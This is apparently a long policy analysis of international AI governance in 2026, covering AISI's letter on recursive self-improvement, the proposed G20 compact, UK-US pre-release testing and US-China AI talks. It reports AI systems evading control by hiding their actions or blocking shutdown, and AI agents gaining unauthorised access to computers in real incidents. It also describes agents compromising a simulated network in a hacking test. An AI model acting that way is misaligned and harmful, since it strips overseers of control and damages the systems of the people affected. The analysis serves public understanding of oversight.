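The specialists read the published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which precautions work, and draft chapters on each. A panel of experts nominated by governments and bodies such as the EU and the United Nations then comments on the drafts. Bengio and the writers decide the final text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary line by line. This slows the work and makes the wording more cautious, but a government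 that has agreed to every line finds it awkward to disown the result. Bengio's team can write faster and more freely because it doesn't need governments to approve its text, but they can then disown the report without that awkwardness.

Experts nominated by the United States, Britain and China sat on the panel for the interim International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024 just before the Seoul summit, and for the first full report of January 2025. Time magazine reported that Britain and China backed the second full report, the latest edition, when it came out in February 2026, but the United States did not. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The American decision probably matters more for politics than for content, since American researchers and companies still publish much of the evidence the report uses.

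The 2025 edition of the report distinguishes two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In the passive case, they stop supervising it properly, perhaps because its decisions are too complex to follow or because everyone has come to trust it. In the active case, the system undermines control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or preventing anyone from shutting it down. Bengio's team defined both cases and collected the relevant experiments, but could not say how likely either is because the experts disagreed. Some found the danger implausible, while others thought it likely.

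Two governments that read the International AI Safety Report will come away with the same list of known facts but may still hold very different views of the risk. It makes no policy recommendations, and governments can't determine from science alone how much risk to accept in return for faster growth or a military advantage. The report relies mainly on published research, while AI companies increasingly use their best models in-house for months before anyone outside sees them. Bengio's team issued two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was falling behind, but publishing more often doesn't give the team access to evidence that companies keep to themselves.

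### AISI's letter

That secrecy is one of the main concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a four-page letter that Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) wrote as AISI's directors. It is dated 29 November 2026, and Burnham released it the next day, when he set out his plan for the G20 to a committee of MPs. The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable successor, which then develops the next.

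The fullest summary comes from the business magazine Inc. Russia. AISI drew on three years of its own tests and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. At Anthropic, Claude models working under human supervision did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither company has automated the whole process.

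AISI's worry holds even without that last step. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss can affect the next model, which may then help check its own successor. Outsiders would learn of this late or never, since companies may use such models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them.

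The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. In AISI's tests of hacking skill, the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own used to double every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If the doubling time stayed at five months, models would handle tasks more than five times as long by the time G20 leaders reached Manchester a year later, compared with less than three times as long at the old rate.

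There are good reasons to read the letter with care. Many of its numbers come from the developers, and a count of agents' working hours measures how much companies use them, not how much good research they produce. AISI describes the conclusion as highly uncertain and lists things that could slow progress, such as shortages of computing power and training data, or AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Burnham asked AISI to set out its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before the committee, according to a source in a Politico report summarised by the Greek site enikos.gr. That makes the letter closer to a case for action than to a balanced survey. The case is still reasonable, and it rests on the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can show about controlling it. Slower progress would narrow that gap only if safety research continued in the meantime.

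### What the Manchester Compact would contain

Burnham had announced in September, at the United Nations in New York, that AI would be the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. The committee hearing added four principles, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists as guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
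- Independent experts can check how well developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Leaders would sign the compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham also wants his own AI institute to help other countries assess frontier models.

Fast reporting of incidents would be the easiest principle for a government to turn into a rule. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in soon after finding it, instead of a month later. Independent checks are harder, because governments would have to agree on who the experts are and what they may see. Human control is harder still. Any government can promise it, but if AISI is right that nobody has reliable evidence of how to control much more capable systems, no government can yet say what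 keeping that promise would involve.

None of the four principles limits how capable a model may become or how quickly companies may build it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation in a November 2026 essay that included measures to manage the pace of frontier development, alongside testing and audits. Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days before the hearing. The omission of such limits from the principles may be deliberate, since a proposal to slow AI down would make American agreement even less likely.

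The principles still lack much detail. Burnham and his staff worked on them over the weekend before the Monday hearing, according to enikos.gr, and Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said afterwards that they still needed a great deal of work. A Labour MP described the government's approach as chaos and doubted that Beijing or Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Others who know the discussions defend Burnham's sincerity, pointing to months of increasingly worrying briefings and to a cyberattack in late November that forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham says the attackers used AI tools, although investigators have not yet established who they were.

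AISI is responsible for supplying the detail. It plans to publish draft standards for discussion before the G20's December 2026 summit in Miami, where Burnham takes over the presidency from Trump. According to Inc. Russia, the standards will cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated AI research, and risk management. These topics follow closely from the letter. Each developer now decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether it follows its own rules. A common standard would at least let people compare companies. The standards will be voluntary, and Andrew Strait, who worked on societal resilience at AISI until August, expects that complete standards would take years.

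### Getting Washington and Beijing to agree

The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block the compact. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* observes that a country with most of the leading developers gains less from international oversight than a country with none. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. G20 leaders are due to formally adopt the Carolina Principles at his golf club in Miami, just before he hands the G20 presidency to Burnham.

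The two projects are partly compatible. The Carolina Principles advise against new regulatory bodies but encourage governments to work with industry on vetting new technology, and AISI's voluntary standards could be presented as that kind of work. According to enikos.gr, some people in the British government have a two-stage plan along these lines. They would start with technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. They would then seek a formal global agreement on regulation, which they expect the United States, China or both to resist. The first stage looks achievable by November 2027, but the second would require Trump to reverse a position that his administration has just persuaded the entire G20 to endorse.

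Less is known about what Beijing would want. China has signed most of the broad declarations since 2023 and promotes its own world AI organisation, but it is suspicious of Western safety rules. Business Standard reports that in the week of the North Carolina meeting, an account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to gain control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. Chinese officials could easily see a British standard the same way if British and American experts had written it largely around American models. AISI would do well to involve Chinese scientists early in the drafting, though the published plan does not include this.

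Time is another difficulty. Burnham told MPs that the world couldn't wait until the Manchester summit to act. But no session on AI is expected in Miami, where the war in Ukraine will dominate. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, told Politico that officials usually meet in December or January and again in March to settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree. A detailed text is therefore unlikely before spring.

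### The statement Britain did not sign

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a more ambitious text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories are leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. News reports often mistakenly give the number of countries as 22. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries that signed. The United States, China, Britain and France did not, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes.

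The signatories want companies to accept mandatory tests before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. This would revive the idea of thresholds, which Paris had dropped, but the call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. Stubb personally prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, while Støre hopes that Britain's G20 presidency will take up the matter, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"*, a Romanian summary of another Politico report.

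Burnham's principles, which came ten weeks later, share this text's support for human control, openness about incidents and independent evaluation. The main differences are the mandatory tests and the new institution, which are also the parts the American government would like least. Someone familiar with the British government's thinking told Politico that Britain stayed out because ministers wanted cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House, mitk.am reports.

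Britain may have been tactically right not to join the signatories. Only five of the G20's 19 member countries signed the call, so the G20 cannot adopt it as it stands, and Burnham could hardly have presented himself as a neutral host if he had joined them. But he was asking other governments to take a stand on AI while declining to join the one group that had done so. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worries that France, Canada and the EU will push Britain out of the process if they get the chance.

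### Whether Britain can bring rivals together

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham called Britain an "honest broker" in his September speech. The best evidence for this claim is the Bletchley summit, where Britain got American and Chinese officials to endorse one text on catastrophic risk when their governments agreed on little else about technology. However, the American administration at the time favoured safety summits, and the text required nothing of its signatories.

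Burnham's model is the G20's response to the financial crisis of 2008. Small working groups drew up principles, which each country then put into practice at home, and he said the method had worked, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The method suits AI quite well because it leaves each government to write its own law, but the circumstances are different. Banks had already failed in several G20 countries by the time Gordon Brown hosted the group in London in 2009, and the American government wanted a joint response. AI failures have so far done limited damage, and it is the American government that needs persuading. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, already asked the G20 for an AI compact at the Johannesburg summit in 2025, despite American opposition, as Anirban Bhaumik reported in the Deccan Herald.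 A year later the group adopted the Carolina Principles instead.

Britain's strongest asset is AISI. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that the institute gives the country international standing "that capital cannot buy". Few governments could write a credible technical standard for monitoring frontier models, and those that can't have a good reason to let AISI do it. But the institute's expertise depends on access to new models, which it doesn't control. In September 2026 the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from Britain until American testers had cleared them, mitk.am reports. The Financial Times found that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If AISI sees models late, it can still write standards, but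 it will have more trouble showing that they fit the newest systems.

Britain has few alternatives if it loses access to the most advanced AI capabilities. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, say it is unclear whether and on what terms the country will get them. Building its own would be slow and expensive, since industrial electricity costs about three times as much as in the United States and some data centres face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection.

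Britain could legislate and set conditions for access to its market, but so far it has chosen not to. The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This leaves Burnham asking other countries for transparency and independent checks that British law doesn't require of anyone, though ministers can argue that a law passed alone would drive companies away. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a law would give other governments a model to copy and would remain in force if the G20 talks failed.

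Britain looks well placed to get technical standards written but unlikely to get either great power to accept binding rules. It could instead go ahead without them. One official told Politico that the approach was close to a "coalition of the willing", the name for the countries that have pledged to support Ukraine, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers work together. Such a coalition would govern few frontier developers directly, but it could make safety standards a condition of selling AI to its members. If the EU joined, American companies would be very reluctant to lose access to that market. Rules on products for sale would not cover the models that worry AISI most, which companies use internally and may never sell. To cover those models, the coalition would have to make market access depend on how a company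 behaves inside its own laboratories, in a country whose government has not joined.

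## Joint testing of models by the British and American institutes

Britain already gets early access to some American models without such a law. This access comes through voluntary testing, which AISI developed alongside its American counterpart under an agreement the two governments signed in 2024. The White House's September 2026 request put that access in doubt.

### The memorandum of April 2024

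Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes would develop a shared approach to testing, including common methods and infrastructure, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also do research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information about all their work.

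The promise to share information applies only as far as national laws and contracts allow. If a developer's contract with one institute keeps a finding confidential, the other institute may never hear of it. The summary also gives neither institute a right to see unreleased models, which each institute accesses through separate voluntary agreements with each developer. OpenAI and Anthropic first made such agreements with the American institute in 2024, and both continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026.

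### How a test before release works

The developer gives government testers a version of the model before public release. CAISI says that developers frequently reduce or remove the safeguards first. Testers learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to try, and an attacker may find a way round the refusals. Testers also look for ways round the refusals so that the developer can block them before launch.

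Both institutes focus on model abilities that could do serious damage, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Specialists from other American agencies can join, and some of the work may take place on classified systems.

The developer and government officials see the results, but the public sees only what the institute publishes and what the developer puts in the model's system card, a document describing its tests and known risks. Outsiders often can't tell which models the testers have seen. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access, the government replied that it does not give "a running commentary".

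If the result is bad, the developer decides whether to fix the fault, add safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). CAISI can't block a release either, but other parts of the American government have stronger tools. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI, which seems to have tested the model days earlier, had little influence on that decision.

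### From o1 to Zero Energy

One of the first joint tests was of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The two institutes published their results in December 2024. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best earlier model used for comparison solved 35%. The British institute had its own set of 47 challenges, and o1 solved 36% of those the institute rated as apprentice level, against 46% for the best earlier model. The American gap was only four challenges, so chance may explain some of the disagreement between the two results. Still, either set of results alone would have given too simple a picture, which is a good argument for having two testers.

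AISI's newest test, Zero Energy, is far harder. It is a simulated company network that AISI built with SpecterOps, an American security firm, without planting a route for an attacker to find. An AI agent starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the part that holds the company's research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

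| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said he had expected this series of tests to last much longer. AISI also saw the agents form hypotheses about how the defences worked, run experiments to check them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier networks.

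The simulated company was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. Nobody was watching for intruders, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections because it clashed with the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected services more directly than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable than any claim about real companies, because all three models faced the same test.

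OpenAI says AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company released the model to customers in November with tighter safeguards against risky hacking requests, about two weeks before AISI published its findings on 1 December.

Press accounts of Zero Energy do not mention any role for CAISI. The two institutes' latest known joint test was of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, which they could examine without permission because its weights are open.

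### Two institutes with different jobs

The two institutes began with almost the same name and purpose. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or free speech. This narrowed AISI's work but did not change its basic task. It still studies whether people can keep control of AI, as its November letter to Burnham shows.

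The American change went further. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took "Safety" out of the American institute's name in June 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. CAISI still tests American models for dangerous abilities, but NIST says CAISI's duties now also include studying rival countries' systems, protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensuring American dominance of international standards. These duties make it an awkward partner for AISI, which is drafting the standards that Burnham wants the G20 to adopt.

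AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million, several times CAISI's budget. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of AISI's, counting only CAISI's regular $10 million a year. Transformer adds half of a two-year $10 million loan, which brings CAISI to about $15 million for the year and makes AISI's funding almost six times as large. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

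In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the ban either ended or did not cover Chinese systems.

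CAISI's scientists aren't necessarily worse than AISI's, and Transformer describes them as some of the best technical people in Washington. But the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found others that stayed confidential, but the public can't credit it for those.

### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

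AISI's position looked strong in June 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

Two weeks earlier, however, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the American government to preview the most capable models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, explains that American officials see a model before any other trusted partner does, and that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The rest of the framework is also confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

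Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a small group of approved partners that did not include AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Both sides have confirmed AISI's exclusion. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations", and de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had it. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release.

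Anthropic's reason is less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises Trump on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is therefore well sourced, but neither the White House nor the two companies confirmed it publicly at the time. The timing makes it likely that the request was why AISI missed Mythos 5.1, but nobody has shown this.

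The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had gone first each time.

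On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

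His statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reported that Google had already said on 30 September that it was taking part in the American preview, so Argon might have reached AISI even if the United States still insisted on going first. Narayan did not list every model under test, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The early testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that OpenAI, at least, was sharing new models again by November, but it does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

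Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but nobody has published when the White House made and withdrew its request. If the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision, the interruption began by 1 September and lasted nearly six weeks.

### The international network

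Other countries depend on American developers in the same way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. In May 2024 the leaders meeting in Seoul agreed to link such bodies, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. In December 2025 the members dropped "Safety" from this name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

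The network's main practical work is running the same test at several institutes and comparing the results, because a small change in how testers word a question or score an answer can alter a model's result. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in late 2024, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in different languages, and its tendency to invent facts when summarising text. An exercise in 2025 tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. These exercises improve the tests, but they don't give small countries early access to the next frontier model.

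China does not belong to the network. It was absent from the leaders' session in Seoul where the idea began, and it had no comparable national body when the network started. As a result, the institutes testing Chinese open-weight models have no regular way to compare methods with the scientists who know those models best. China could join exercises on public models without seeing anyone's secrets. Tests for hacking or weapons skills would be harder to share, because a good test partly shows what an attacker needs.

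A South Korean official told MLex that the US government's direct influence over the release of models such as Mythos had also caused unease among the leading member institutes.

### What Britain can do about its dependence

AISI had money, staff and a good record with both companies, but its access was still not secure. An American company can refuse AISI with few consequences, but refusing the White House is riskier, as Anthropic had learned in June when its models came under export controls. The United States did not have to break the 2024 memorandum to interrupt the tests, because the published terms do not promise Britain early access. In practice, the seemingly voluntary arrangement between AISI and the companies also needed the American government's consent.

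There is a reasonable case for letting the United States test first. A model with its safeguards removed is dangerous to share, and the country where it was built has a fair claim to repair its own networks before others see it. How much this disadvantages Britain depends on the timing. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day for a run of Zero Energy, so AISI could still do some useful tests if it got the model two weeks before launch. If the American review ended the day before launch, AISI could only report faults after the product was on sale.

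The United States would also lose, because American users are safer when AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, and CAISI has too little money to replace that work easily. This may help explain why the administration gave way so quickly, if it did, though no official has given a reason. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British fears that the United States alone would review frontier AI. Other governments would then have to trust a confidential process run by the country with the most to gain from the models.

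Britain could pass a law to compel access, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, but a law that applied to models on the British market would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which nobody in Britain could use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and do more work that doesn't require it, such as research on verification and on ways to trace what AI agents do. Evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Such work would make AISI harder to ignore but would not make up for seeing new models late.

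A more direct remedy would be to revise the memorandum to cover unreleased models and set a maximum delay between American and British access. The United States could still get access first, and AISI would know the longest it would have to wait. The new terms would be no more enforceable than the old ones, but a future White House would have to openly break a written commitment to disregard them.

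## Talks between the American and Chinese governments

The United States and China have no agreement on testing like the British-American memorandum. Their officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva, but held no second round for more than two years. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In November, according to the American side, their presidents also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions made with AI.

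None of this limits what either country may build, and the published terms are only a few sentences long. The incident channel may be the most useful part, since American agents have already broken into a foreign government's computers without anyone there noticing. Whether the channel works will depend on details neither government has published.

### From Geneva to Beijing

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Delegations held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the dangers of advanced AI and what they saw as China's misuse of it, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed.

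Biden and Xi got further on a narrower subject in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so each can now quote the other's statement. The promise was easy to make, since neither government had announced any plan to let a machine decide. It also does not rule out using AI to search radar data for signs of an attack or to recommend what to do to a president who has only minutes to respond.

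Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and a Chinese spokesperson announced that they had agreed to begin talks on AI between their governments. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, noted that the White House had not confirmed this, although Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists writing for Stanford's DigiChina project were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

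In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September. According to five unnamed sources relayed by Quartz (2026), they would be the first official talks on AI under Trump, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators took the plan as a sign of American weakness, believing that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race. That reading may well be wrong, but it makes talks harder to start. If asking for safety talks looks like an admission of falling behind, each government has a reason to wait for the other to ask.

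### The September agreement

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism and said it would use the mechanism to keep in close touch with the Americans.

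Trade negotiators are an odd choice for AI safety talks, but this was their eighth round, so they already had a routine, and Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China. However, tariffs and farm sales are on the same agenda, which makes it tempting to trade a safety measure for a concession elsewhere, or to withhold it when a tariff dispute goes badly. Also, most of the people who understand how models fail work elsewhere, in laboratories and testing institutes.

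The day after the New York talks, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on an emergency line and that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. He wanted them to reach a common view of the main risks, including agents that escape their developers' control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House released a fact sheet on the results late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own version the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording. The Chinese wording appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which quotes the foreign ministry, and in *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua.

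| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Dialogue | Established, to exchange views on risks and benefits | Agreement to establish it, for the same purpose |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish it | Agreement to establish it |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

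The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, but Beijing has continued to say AI, including in its account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. His officials use it for the whole technology, so for now the two governments mean the same thing. The difference could matter in a more detailed agreement, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A lawyer who read "SI incident" that way could argue that no incident so far has qualified. Negotiators could avoid the problem by describing what a system did, such as breaking into a computer without permission, without referring to its level of intelligence.

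The lack of a definition of "incident" is a bigger gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Different agencies would handle each of these, so the definition also determines who should use the channel.

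Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and set out three aims for the November round of US-China AI talks, in a piece Wallstreetcn reprinted as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first was a shared way of grading risks, so that both sides would agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for the channel between the two governments, covering which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The third was to place AI talks in a wider setting where China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

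The first two aims are sensible and go further than anything in the published agreement. The American government would find it difficult to accept a penalty for failing to report, because it has no reliable way of learning about incidents from its own companies. The third aim looks more like a bid for influence over world rules, which Trump opposes. A state-linked account can also suggest ideas that Chinese negotiators never proposed, so these aims are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

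### The Shenzhen meeting and the round due in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that, besides setting up the channel, the two countries expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. That would be a real addition to the September terms, because China has so far stayed outside the international work on testing.

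Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, reported in Romanian by HotNews in *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

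Trump's answer shows why it matters whether officials also met separately. Two presidents can quickly agree that accidents are bad, but others have to define what counts as an incident. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a separate round of AI talks for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. On 24 November, a caption beside an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month.

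Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round took place. Beijing does publicise such meetings. In the same week, its Commerce Ministry announced that a working group on farm trade had met in Beijing, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. Officials may have postponed the AI round, or held it without announcing it. Washington may instead regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since the White House had committed only to one "by November". The only publicly recorded AI exchange that month was the presidents' own conversation, which settled none of the details of the channel.

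### What an incident channel needs

Neither government can warn the other about an AI incident that it has not heard about. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Neither country fully does this. California's reporting law serves only the state, the federal accord is voluntary, and China's rules on generative AI may not cover a model that a laboratory uses in-house.

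The two governments also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggested reporting any case in which an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. The incidents of 2026 show a problem with both. OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' conduct, so a rule that covered every unauthorised access could make the few dangerous cases hard to find among dozens of trivial ones. But a rule based on serious harm would probably have left out the Medicare break-in, which Australian officials classed as low impact. It would also delay the warning until after the harm.

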